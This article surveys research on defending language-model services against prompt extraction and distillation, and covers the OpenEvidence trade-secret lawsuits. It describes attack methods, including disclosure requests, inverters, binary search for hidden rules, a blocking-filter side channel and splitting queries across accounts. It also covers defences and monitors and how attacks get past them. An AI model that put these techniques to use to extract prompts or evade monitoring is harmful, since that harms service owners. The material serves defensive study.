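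Libon, Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better-resourced copier. The original test assumed someone who asked each of 5,231 questions once and trained on the unedited answers. The new test covered the five defence settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. Cleaning up the collected text, which required no extra queries, raised the student's accuracy above that of an untrained student at every setting. Doubling the number of queries almost removed the defence's effect at the three weakest settings.

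At the stronger settings, customers get more wrong answers and must repeat their questions more often. Libon and colleagues therefore allowed the copier as many queries per question as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. The student then recovered almost completely at these settings too. This is a problem for any provider that combines the defence with a strict query limit, because honest customers need more queries as the defence damages the replies more.

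The result also depended on details of the interface. One extra input option, which Anthropic has removed from its newer models, raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. Libon and colleagues tested only one defence, but they found that other studies made the same assumption about the copier. These include *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark that includes a defence where a second model paraphrases each reply before the customer sees it.

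Some companies already alter their models' inputs or outputs to hinder distillation. Libon and colleagues cite the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which contained two such measures. One adds descriptions of fake tools to the system prompt, and the other replaces some of the model's reasoning with a summary. OpenAI also shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning.

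### Protecting a model without spoiling its answers

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that changes the model's writing style when it detects a malicious query and leaves other replies alone. It adds fixed numbers to the model's internal states, which is meant to disrupt a student's training while keeping the answers correct. The idea draws on earlier evidence that students improve at reasoning largely by imitating their teacher's style. But this defence also depends on detection, so it would miss a copier whose queries look ordinary and would alter the replies to an honest customer flagged by mistake.

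In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) changed only the random numbers used to pick tokens. They did not rely on detection or change the model's probabilities. The service sorts queries into groups by meaning, and the random numbers for each reply depend on the group and on how many queries the same account has already sent in that group.

Someone with one account sees each possible reply with its normal probability, and asking again produces a fresh random reply. But two accounts that send the same question as their first query in a group get the same random numbers, and therefore the same reply. A copier who did this from 50 accounts would receive 50 copies of one reply instead of 50 independent replies.

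Diao and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the model generates samples without any query. If each of K accounts collects T samples, the copier would normally have KT independent examples, but the defence leaves only T different ones. Their bound on the gap between the student's training error and its error on new examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as without the defence.

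For the language tests, they used a teacher with 397 billion parameters and ten wordings of each question. To allow for mistakes in grouping, they gave wordings in the same group the same random numbers only 70% of the time. The table shows the percentage of problems that each student solved. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a programming test. The last column shows how much of the usual improvement the student kept under the defence.

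| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary replies | Trained on defended replies | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5 | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

The defence slowed distillation but did not stop it. Every student still gained more than half of the usual improvement, so competitors could have found the defended replies well worth collecting.

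A test with image generators suggests that the protection depends on how closely the accounts' random numbers match. The student's image-quality score, where lower is better, worsened only from 8.5 to 9.2 with a mixture of shared and independent random numbers and 70% of queries assigned to the intended group. It worsened to 29.8 with fully shared random numbers and perfect grouping.

The method is "lossless" only for people with one account. An organisation that sends similar questions from many accounts, such as a university running a large evaluation, would get less varied replies, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving such users separate access without the defence. They also acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against a copier who works out how the service groups queries and adapts. Because each account's replies follow the same probabilities as they would without the defence,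 the method does not limit what a copier can learn from a single account.

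## Which output restrictions would protect a prompt?

A company cannot hide its prompt completely without making it useless, because a restriction that hid the behaviour the prompt produces would hide it from customers too. The company can still limit what its replies reveal. Several restrictions largely stop a model from reciting its prompt in tests, but it is harder to stop someone from inferring the wording.

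### The limit in principle

Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out in *PromptKeeper* that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. A reply reveals nothing about the prompt only if its probability is the same under every prompt the company might have written. Suppose a customer asks the shop for a $55 refund. If the assistant is just as likely to approve it under a $50 limit as under a $60 limit, the reply reveals nothing about the limit, but the limit also has no effect on that request.

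A company could settle for partial secrecy and use differential privacy to specify how much. It would first choose pairs of prompts that outsiders should find hard to tell apart. The service would then guarantee that no reply is more than e^ε times as likely under one prompt of a pair as under the other. The table applies this guarantee to two prompts that differ only in their refund limit. It shows how far apart the approval rates for a $55 request could be, and how much a single reply could change a copier's odds on which limit the prompt contains.

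| ε | Approval rate with a $60 limit | Approval rate with a $50 limit | Largest change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 20 times |

In the first row, the assistant's answer is almost random. In the last, the refund limit mostly works, but a single reply nearly reveals it. The protection also weakens with each reply, because the values of ε add up. Even at ε = 0.1, 46 replies could change the odds a hundredfold. The guarantee covers only the pairs that the company named, so protecting the refund limit this way would not protect the preference for the shop's own brand.

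The prospects are better if the company wants to hide only the wording. Take the earlier example of a prompt with 2,000 bits of wording but only 15 bits of behaviour. If the replies depended on the wording only through those 15 bits, a copier couldn't learn the other 1,985 from any number of replies. An ordinary model doesn't meet this condition, because every comma in the prompt slightly changes the probabilities of its replies. But a company can try to get closer to it.

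Most output restrictions remove part of what the model wrote. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot add information about the prompt, but it may leave the useful part. Suppose the model writes "I'm sorry, I can't approve $55 myself, but a colleague will look at it today", and the shop shows the customer only "Passed to staff". This hides the assistant's manner but still reveals that it can't approve $55, which is the one fact a copier needs to find the limit.

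The inequality doesn't cover a filter that compares each reply with the prompt, and such a filter can reveal information about the prompt that the reply did not.

### Token probabilities and temperature

In 2023, Morris and colleagues wrote that the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt was to return text without token probabilities and set the temperature to zero.

Withholding the probabilities removes a rich source of information. Morris and colleagues' inverter reached a BLEU score of 58.3 with the full set of probabilities, but only 25.6 with one text reply. Rounding, the milder defence for classifiers, has no equivalent once the probabilities are withheld. *PLeak* (2024) notes that it doesn't apply to services whose output is a sequence of words.

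A year later, a text-only inverter that Zhang and colleagues trained on 64 replies per prompt recovered prompts exactly almost as often as the inverter that used probabilities, and its token F1 was slightly higher, at 79.5 against 75.7. So withholding probabilities forces a copier to collect more replies, but it did not keep short user prompts secret.

Setting the temperature to zero should stop a copier from learning more by repeating a question. But it can backfire on APIs that let customers adjust a chosen token's score. Without randomness, a customer can find the exact adjustment that changes the model's choice and easily work out the hidden probabilities from it. Morris and colleagues recognised this and, elsewhere in their paper, suggested random sampling as a defence. The two recommendations are compatible only if the company also removes customers' control over scores.

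In tests of several sampling settings, an inverter that received the resulting probabilities worked best at a temperature of 1. It did worse at higher and lower temperatures and when the service discarded unlikely tokens. The settings that protected the prompt better also changed the model's output more.

No later text-only result tests the advice exactly. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for user prompts and 0.8 for system prompts, but never zero. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 for user prompts reduced the BLEU score from 56.9 to 45.0, so a lower temperature seems to help the company. But a copier could still get several replies at temperature zero by asking different questions. For each system prompt, Zhang and colleagues obtained their 64 short statements from just four questions, each of which asked for sixteen different items.

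Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested disclosure more directly in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They sent up to 105 requests per hidden prompt to 11 models and used only the text of the replies. They counted a success if their best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Average success by model ranged from 67.9% to 95.2%. When they repeated the test on three models with random sampling at a temperature of 1, success changed by between −11.8 and +0.2 percentage points. Since they present random sampling as a departure from their main set-up, the main results presumably came from replies with little or no randomness. If so, the recommended settings had failed against simple requests for disclosure months before Morris and colleagues called them foolproof.

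Withholding token probabilities or setting the temperature to zero would do little to prevent a functional copy. A copier who wants to match the assistant's replies needs only the replies themselves, and a lower temperature can make two prompts easier or harder to tell apart. Withholding probabilities would not affect chat users, though some developers rely on them. A temperature of zero changes the service more. A customer who asks for another suggestion in the same words gets the same one, and an assistant that mildly prefers the shop's own brand may recommend it every time.

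### Hidden reasoning and final answers

Agents produce a lot of text that users don't need, such as their reasoning and records of tool calls. A company that hides this text removes a valuable source for a copier. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks succeeded after a few dozen queries when the reasoning was visible and after roughly a thousand when it was not.

In pilot studies by Li and colleagues, an attack on hidden prompts also did worse when it saw only final answers. The drop was larger when they compared whole sentences than when they compared individual words.

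The attack also did worse on more complex prompts, so a long, structured prompt may get some protection even when replies are unrestricted. But the attack came from earlier work on simpler services, so both results show only how well these conditions protect a prompt from an attacker who has not prepared for them.

Hiding an agent's reasoning did not stop people from copying its behaviour. In Tsai and colleagues' main experiment, copies made without access to the reasoning still recovered about 65% of the benefit of the hidden skills on average. But hiding the reasoning can matter when the procedure is hard to guess from its results. In the 30-skill study, one copy that had scored below its floor became fully accurate once the service showed its reasoning.

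A company can go further and show only an agent's action, such as a click on a refund button. A click can't contain the text of a prompt, but a form or an email can, so the protection depends on which actions the agent can take. The main drawback for customers is that they can no longer check how the agent reached its answer, which matters far more for a tax return than for a $20 refund.

### Short replies and fixed menus

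If a service can give only k different replies, each one reveals at most log₂ k bits. If the shop's assistant can answer only "approved", "passed to staff", "more information needed" or "not a refund request", each reply reveals at most two bits. A copier who accepts a 10% chance of failure would then need at least 900 replies to recover the 2,000-bit prompt. But a binary search could still find a refund limit between $1 and $64 in six requests, because it needs only the replies "approved" and "passed to staff". A narrow format therefore protects a long text much better than it protects a simple rule.

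Shortening free-form replies achieves much less. Zhang and colleagues cut the chat model's replies off after 64 tokens and still recovered 21.1% of user prompts exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a reply of that length can carry almost 1,000 bits. Protection seems to depend on how freely the model can choose its words. In Li and Klabjan's test, for example, the five identical cat drawings concealed the general instruction.

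A service could also let users choose only from a fixed list of questions. Zhang and colleagues note that users of such a service can't ask for the prompt directly, but they designed their method to work there, using only questions that the service supports or that the model itself suggests. Even from the assistant's descriptions of itself, the inverter recovered little of the exact wording of real GPT Store prompts. A company could also leave questions about the assistant off the list. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much an inverter could recover from answers only about, say, delivery times and opening hours.

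A fixed list of questions and a temperature of zero would together set a firm limit on what a copier could learn about the prompt. If the shop's assistant accepted only 20 questions and always gave the same reply to each, a copier who had collected all 20 replies could learn nothing more. But they would also have copied the whole service, since a list of those replies would behave exactly like the original. In the case of the prompt with the secret keyword "CHANGE", a fixed list would prevent anyone from discovering the keyword but would also make it unusable, even for the owner.

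### Blocking replies that contain the prompt

Many developers simply tell the model not to reveal its prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that this offers little protection. The researchers sent publicly known requests for disclosure to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and concluded that 1,064 leaked their prompts. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Some of the recovered prompts may contain errors, because developers did not confirm every leak. For unconfirmed leaks, the researchers required consistent text in at least seven of ten repeats and the agreement of two reviewers.

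An output filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested one that returned an empty reply whenever the model's text shared five consecutive tokens with the prompt. It cut the success rate of their original extraction requests to zero for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

They then asked for the prompt in an altered form from which they could restore the text. This worked better on models that followed the instruction well. The filter still stopped nearly every attempt on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They recovered 35% of prompts on average from a larger Vicuna, and 72% from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 95% without the filter. Current models follow such instructions much better, so the filter would probably protect their prompts less.

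Jiang and colleagues tested a filter that compared meanings by measuring the cosine similarity between the reply and the prompt. It reduced leakage considerably, but its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so the filter could miss a reply that translated the prompt into French.

Blocking a reply can also reveal information about the prompt, because the filter's decision depends on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with a hidden prompt that told an email assistant to write no more than 100 words, and a filter that blocked replies revealing the limit. They had the assistant repeat sentences that each contained a guess at the number. The service returned the sentence when the guess was far from 100, but returned nothing when it was close. A user who had never seen the prompt could therefore find the approximate limit by noting which guesses were blocked. To keep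 a prompt secret, the company has to hide the fact that the filter blocked a reply, as well as the reply itself. This isn't necessary when blocking harmful content, because the aim there is only to keep the content from the user.

These filters do nothing to stop a copier who asks ordinary questions. In the 30-skill study, the filter on shared wording blocked none of the replies the copier collected. Honest customers also ask ordinary questions, so the filters should rarely inconvenience them, although a customer who asks about the returns policy may get no answer if the reply quotes the policy word for word.

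### Replacing suspect replies

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, replaces a suspect reply instead of blocking it. The service generates a new reply to the same message using a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. When they ran the test again with the email assistant, it repeated the guessed sentence every time, whether or not the guess was close to 100.

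PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to decide which replies are suspect. For each reply, the service calculates the average log-probability of its tokens, given the real prompt and the user's message. It compares this average with two reference distributions that the company prepares in advance, the first from replies the model wrote with the prompt and the second from replies it wrote without the prompt, to messages unrelated to it. The reply passes if its average fits the second distribution well enough.

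The company chooses an error rate, α, for this test. If the reference distributions were exact, setting α to 0.05 would let at most 5% of replies that depend on the prompt pass as independent of it. This formal guarantee is limited because a reply that passes could still reveal the entire prompt, and the expected number of passing replies grows with the number of queries. The guarantee also rests on approximations, because the test reduces a whole reply to one number and estimates both distributions from samples.

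The first reference distribution comes from replies to real-world queries, so it represents the replies that customers normally get. If the method is read literally, setting α to 0.05 would replace about 95% of them. But Jiang and colleagues report a good balance between secrecy and adherence to the prompt at this setting. Raising α towards 0.5 improved adherence further but slightly weakened protection.

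They tested the defence on 79 prompts from the GPT Store, using Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of attacks they asked the model to disclose its prompt, and in the other they used Zhang and colleagues' text-only inverter. The table shows the token F1 score of the recovered text. The last column shows the share of the attacker's advantage over the no-prompt baseline that the defence removed.

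| Model | Attack | No defence | PromptKeeper | No prompt | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Requests for disclosure | 56.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 99% |
| Mistral | Requests for disclosure | 59.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | Ordinary questions | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 78% |
| Mistral | Ordinary questions | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 | 60% |

PromptKeeper almost eliminated disclosure in this test. It also made a prompt's wording substantially harder to infer from ordinary replies, though this effect was weaker and the scores for ordinary questions varied widely between prompts. Evidence of such a defence is rare. PromptKeeper gives some users replies that ignore the prompt. This also limits what a copier can learn about the behaviour from those replies, but customers who receive them get less of the service.

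PromptKeeper can also check a reply as it streams to the user and switch to the dummy prompt partway through. But the company running it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which a business that rents a closed model may not have. Prompts that change with every request are also a problem, because each new prompt needs its own reference distributions.

### Removing the text from the model's input

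All the restrictions so far leave the prompt's text where the model can repeat it. Some researchers have replaced the text with numbers that have a similar effect on the model. *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, also replaces the original prompt with a proxy.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* tests its numerical prompts with the 105 requests from the study by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito. On average, between 11 and 27 of the requests, depending on the prompt, revealed at least 90% of a prompt written as ordinary text, but none revealed that much of a numerical prompt. With the threshold lowered to 50%, only one reply counted as a leak of a numerical prompt, because it happened to contain the word "poetic".

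Most of these prompts only set a style, such as a pirate accent, which anyone could identify from a single reply. The researchers also disguised one long anime character prompt from the GPT Store. The disguised version's replies were as close to the original's as those from a second run of the original. With full access to the model, the researchers tried to reconstruct the text from the numbers and recovered fragments such as "pirate accent". None of their three attacks tried to infer the prompt from ordinary replies.

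Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, put the instructions deeper inside the model, in a system vector, which is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal state at a middle layer. To find the vector, they collected replies to 800 questions for each application, once with the text prompt and once without. They then adjusted the vector until it made the first set of replies more probable and the second set less probable.

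Cao and colleagues tested five leaked prompts on three models, using ten kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated how closely the recovered text resembled the true prompt, from 1 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 3.6 to 8.4 with no defence and from 1.2 to 3.7 with the system vector. The higher ratings with the system vector suggest that some of the content still leaked. When the researchers repeated an attack, the recovered texts differed in wording but were similar in meaning, so the model could apparently still paraphrase its instructions.

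The search for an obfuscated prompt starts from random values and adjusts them to match the original prompt's outputs on a set of questions. If the search uses nothing else about the original, the data-processing inequality guarantees that neither the final values nor any reply the model generates from them can reveal more about the original's wording than those outputs did. Those outputs may still reveal a great deal, because the search matches token probabilities, which in theory can identify a prompt. The researchers write that their method does not guarantee a result free of meaningful information.

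These methods don't protect against a functional copy, since they are meant to preserve the behaviour. Like a copier, the owner can also miss rules that the questions don't cover. If none of the 800 questions mentions a burst pressure cooker, the vector will probably lack that rule, although the owner, unlike the copier, knows the rule exists and can add questions about it. The owner must also be able to feed numbers into the model, which customers of a text-only API cannot do.

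### How three defences did in a retest

Yang and colleagues compared PromptKeeper, obfuscated prompts, system vectors and four defences that only add text to the prompt. They used 50 system prompts, with 200 requests for disclosure per model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. A language model scored how much of the prompt leaked and how useful the ordinary replies were, both from 1 to 10. The table gives the range of scores across the four defences that add text.

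| Defence | Leakage: Llama 2 | Leakage: Llama 3.1 | Leakage: Mistral | Usefulness: Llama 2 | Usefulness: Llama 3.1 | Usefulness: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 5.4–6.1 | 5.6–7.1 | 5.3–6.4 | 7.1–7.6 | 7.1–7.6 | 6.0–7.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Obfuscated prompt | 1.1 | 1.1 | Not tested | 4.3 | 5.3 | Not tested |
| System vector | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

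Obfuscated prompts and system vectors again prevented nearly all disclosure. PromptKeeper did well on two models, but on Llama 3.1 it leaked about as much as the defences that only added text. Replies were much less useful with any of these three defences than with added text.

This contradicts the original studies. Cao and colleagues found that replies under a system vector were almost as useful as those under the text prompt, even on 200 new questions per application from a different question writer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of real prompts is too varied for a limited set of training questions to cover. They also found that harmless replies to open-ended questions varied more in probability than PromptKeeper's test assumes, so the test raised more false alarms. That fits the concern that the test would flag most normal replies because of its reference distribution.

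The retest may be somewhat harsh on these defences, because Yang and colleagues were also proposing their own, which trains a short numerical prompt to keep the model's attention on an instruction not to reveal the text. They report similar protection, with replies over 33% more useful on average than under the other two numerical methods. Still, low usefulness may partly explain the low leakage, since a model that follows only half of its instructions has less to reveal.

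### Tested and inferred effects

The table separates effects that researchers have measured from those inferred only by reasoning. "Partly tested" means researchers tested similar conditions but not the exact restriction.

| Restriction | Effect on copying the wording | Effect on copying the behaviour | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold token probabilities | Tested: removes a rich source, but text alone revealed many short prompts | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: none in a chat window, some for developers |
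| Set the temperature to zero | Partly tested: lower temperatures hindered inversion, but disclosure still worked | Inferred: could help or hinder the copier | Inferred: less varied replies |
| Show only the final answer or action | Tested for answers: weakened an existing attack | Tested for answers: copies of agent skills still recovered much of the benefit | Inferred: results are harder to check |
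| Shorten free-form replies | Tested: 64-token replies revealed many short prompts | Inferred: little effect | Inferred: less detail |
| Allow only a few set replies | Inferred: strong protection for long texts | Inferred: simple rules remain easy to find | Inferred: no explanations |
| Offer a fixed menu of questions | Partly tested: ordinary questions gave rough reconstructions | Inferred: easy to copy in full if the replies never change | Inferred: no other questions |
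| Block replies that overlap with the prompt | Tested: stops exact recitation but not altered forms, and can confirm guesses | Tested: blocked none of a copier's ordinary replies | Inferred: occasional missing answers |
| Replace suspect replies | Tested: strong against disclosure on most models, weaker against inference | Inferred: hinders copying only where customers also lose the prompt's effect | Tested: conflicting results |
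| Replace the prompt's text with numbers | Tested for disclosure: very strong. Not tested for inference | Inferred: no protection | Tested: conflicting results |

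## What else protects a prompt whose behaviour can be copied?

Even if copiers see everything customers see, a company can slow them down by limiting and monitoring their queries. It can also look for copies afterwards, go to court, or design the service so that a copied prompt is worth little on its own.

### Limits on queries

A query limit would have to be very strict to protect small hidden rules. Six requests are enough to find the shop's refund limit, and Tsai and colleagues needed a median of 32 queries to copy an agent skill. Many honest customers would send that many queries.

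Some services set much lower limits for strangers. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), the company's medical chatbot allowed the general public two questions a week. At that rate, 32 queries would take 16 weeks. The 82 queries that Hua and colleagues allowed for most of their skills would take 41 weeks, but someone with 41 accounts could send them all in one week and pool the replies, since they all come from the same prompt. Diao and colleagues' shared random numbers make it pointless to repeat a question from many accounts, but a copier who asks different questions from each account loses little.

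A company can make accounts harder to open. OpenEvidence gave unlimited questions only to doctors who registered with a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number the US government assigns to health-care providers. The complaint alleges that a rival gained access with someone else's number. The public version also ran on a model trained on less data, so a copy of it would not have matched the version doctors used.

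### Monitoring a series of queries

A company can also look for suspicious patterns in a user's messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a monitor that does this without access to the prompt, the replies or the model, so a business that rents a closed model could use it.

AdvGuard first scores each message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an attempt to extract the prompt, and blocks any that score above 0.8. It then compares each remaining message with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if their similarity exceeds a threshold set using 10,000 harmless queries. Repeated rewordings of one request therefore form a cluster, and unrelated questions mostly stay separate. Once a cluster has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually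 strong. If they are, AdvGuard uses a small neural network to decide from the pattern of links whether to block the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on four families of attack: paraphrased requests, automatically mutated requests, text optimised against a stand-in model, and requests written by a trained agent. They mixed one attack message with every nine harmless ones, drawn from five collections that included mathematics problems and general instructions. AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attack messages and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, an existing filter that classifies each message separately, caught only about 35% of the trained agent's messages.

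Ordinary conversations are a harder test because follow-up questions naturally resemble each other. AdvGuard caught every attack message hidden among three collections of conversations, with false-alarm rates of 1.3% to 3.4%. Its first stage alone caught 69% of the attack messages.

These false-alarm rates would matter more in a real service, where attacks are much rarer than the test's one message in ten. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 attacks and flag 999 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. At the test's attack rate, more than nine in ten of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

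The researchers also measured leakage when two of the attacks could adapt to AdvGuard's refusals. The attackers recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the model and the attack, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. AdvGuard's worst result came from the trained agent's attack on Qwen2.5, where 9% of the recovered texts contained the whole prompt and the average ROUGE-L score was 0.52. PromptKeeper did better against that attack, with 3% and 0.34. The targets were small open models, one of them GPT-2 from 2019, and the hidden prompts came from a public collection.

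Every attack in these tests sought disclosure, so the results provide little evidence about functional copying. A copier who searches for the shop's refund limit sends six similar requests. AdvGuard might link them, but six is far below the threshold of 30. Questions about refunds, frying pans and delivery times might not form a cluster. The company could lower the threshold, but it would then flag more customers who ask several questions about the same saucepan.

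Nayan and colleagues also excluded copiers who use several accounts, arguing that splitting queries this way would require more of them and make the replies less useful. This may be true when each request builds on the last, but a copier with a fixed list of ordinary questions can divide it among accounts without asking extra questions.

### Recognising a clone from its replies

A company that can't prevent copying may still want to know whether a rival's assistant runs on the company's prompt. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find out using only the two services' replies.

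The owner sends a set of questions to its own service, collects three replies to each and averages their embeddings. These averages form the fingerprint. It then puts the same questions to the suspected clone and measures how similar the replies are to the fingerprint. Any two assistants will give similar answers to a factual question, so the owner also compares the fingerprint with replies produced under an unrelated prompt from the same field. The gap between the two similarities is the evidence of cloning.

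The August 2026 study collected 288,000 replies from four models, using eight sets of 250 questions. For each set, the researchers wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to serve as the clone, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They reported the AUC, which here is the probability that the gap for the clone on one randomly chosen question is larger than the gap for the unrelated prompt on another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

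| Original service runs on | Suspect on Claude | Suspect on GPT | Suspect on DeepSeek | Suspect on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.967 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| GPT | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.640 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.649 | 0.636 | 0.796 |

The average was 0.876 when both services used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. A rival could therefore make its clone harder to recognise by running it on a different model, which it might want to do anyway to save money. Detection was no better than guessing in 11 of the 128 combinations, although five of those involved a set of questions that had loaded incorrectly.

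The choice of questions matters as much here as it does for someone copying a prompt's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the original and unrelated prompts gave very different replies, the AUC on one set rose from 0.878 to 0.980. The method still worked when the prompt was completely reworded, with AUCs of 0.889 or higher. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, while barely affecting another task.

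The owner asks 25 questions and declares the suspect a clone if more than half of the gaps are positive. Gaps were positive for 78.6% of questions put to clones, so if the questions are independent, this rule catches a clone more than 99.9% of the time. However, the method assumes that innocent services have an average gap of about zero. If their gaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, the rule would wrongly accuse about half of them. Requiring 18 positive gaps out of 25 would lower that to about 2%, but would catch only about 85% of clones.

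A rival that independently wrote a prompt for the same job could fare even worse, because its replies might resemble the original's more than those of an assistant with a different task would, which would tend to make the gaps positive. The comparison prompts in the study all had different tasks, so its results don't show how often this would happen. The clones were paraphrases of the original text, not functional copies built from replies. A good functional copy should leave a similar fingerprint, but a match would not show how the rival had made its prompt.

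### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

How a rival obtained a prompt is central to a claim of trade-secret theft. OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025: Pathway Medical in February, then Doximity and Veracity Health in June. In its complaint against Pathway, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer registered under another professional's identifier and sent dozens of messages designed to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. OpenEvidence said that only a handful of employees could see the prompt and that it had trained the model to resist such requests. It alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained and used at least some of the information.

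Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot replied that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that a failed attempt to acquire a trade secret is not misappropriation, and that OpenEvidence had not identified the secret, even under seal. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

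Doximity then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations in another suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Days later it settled with Veracity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported. Doximity had asked the judge to throw out the remaining case, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The two companies settled in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

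A settlement sets no legal precedent. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, the Pathway case left key issues unanswered, including what counts as "readily ascertainable" by proper means. Under US federal law, information that competitors can readily ascertain this way is not a trade secret. Rutledge (2025) asked whether details can still qualify as trade secrets if a chatbot freely gives them out.

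The lawsuits are an even weaker guide to copying from ordinary use, because the allegations against Pathway concerned attempts to get the prompt disclosed. OpenEvidence accepts in its complaint that companies may test a competitor's normal outputs, which it compares to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink. A soda maker who works out the recipe by tasting has reverse-engineered it, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering or independent development as improper. But OpenEvidence was defending tests that compare products, and did not concede that a rival may use the replies to build a substitute. A court might also take a different view of a copier who opens accounts under false names.

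A company could forbid such copying in its terms of use, but it would have to show that the copier had agreed to them. OpenEvidence said Pathway had accepted its terms by registering. Pathway replied that the terms were not an enforceable contract, partly because the site never asked unregistered users to accept them.

### Treating the prompt as public

A company that can't count on secrecy or the courts can plan for its prompt to become public. OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. The company would put in the prompt only what it could publish without harm, and keep valuable data and access checks on its own servers. The shop's order database, for example, would release a customer's records only to that customer. A rival that copied all five lines of the prompt could build a similarly polite assistant, but it couldn't get the customer records.

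OpenEvidence's complaint offers some support for this approach. The company attributes its service's distinctive quality to a live stream of new medical research, which a competitor with the prompt would still have to obtain. But it also says that the prompt took years of investment and that a rival who had it could skip much of that work. The case for publishing is stronger for a company whose advantage comes mainly from its data.

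Data moved to a server can still be copied if the assistant reveals it to anyone who asks. The copier in the 30-skill study could rebuild small pricing tables this way, but not a large codebook. Data is safer if it is too large to collect through questions, or if the server releases it only to people entitled to see it.

Publishing the prompt also removes the need for defences that inconvenience customers, such as filters that block harmless replies. Customers could check the rules, and in the shop's case they would learn that the assistant favours the shop's own brand when two products suit them equally well. The shop may prefer to keep that instruction secret, but customers have good reason to want to know it.

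### The value of delay

Defenders of secrecy can reply that temporary secrecy can still be worth paying for. If a better prompt earns the shop an extra $2,000 a month until a rival matches it, delaying the rival by three months is worth $6,000, which may be more than the monitoring costs. Revising the prompt often can also help. If the shop did so every month, a copier limited to two questions a week would get only eight or nine replies from each version.

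US trade secret law may also protect a prompt, but only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that publishes its prompt gives up that claim. Simple precautions, such as restricting which employees can see the text, help preserve the claim even if they would not stop a determined copier.

The length of the delay depends on what the prompt contains and who can use the service. A customer with unrestricted access could send 32 queries in an afternoon, but a large codebook or a rule about burst pressure cookers could take far longer to find. Strict query limits would also slow the copier, but if the shop allowed only two questions a week, it would have to refuse ordinary customers who needed to ask a third.
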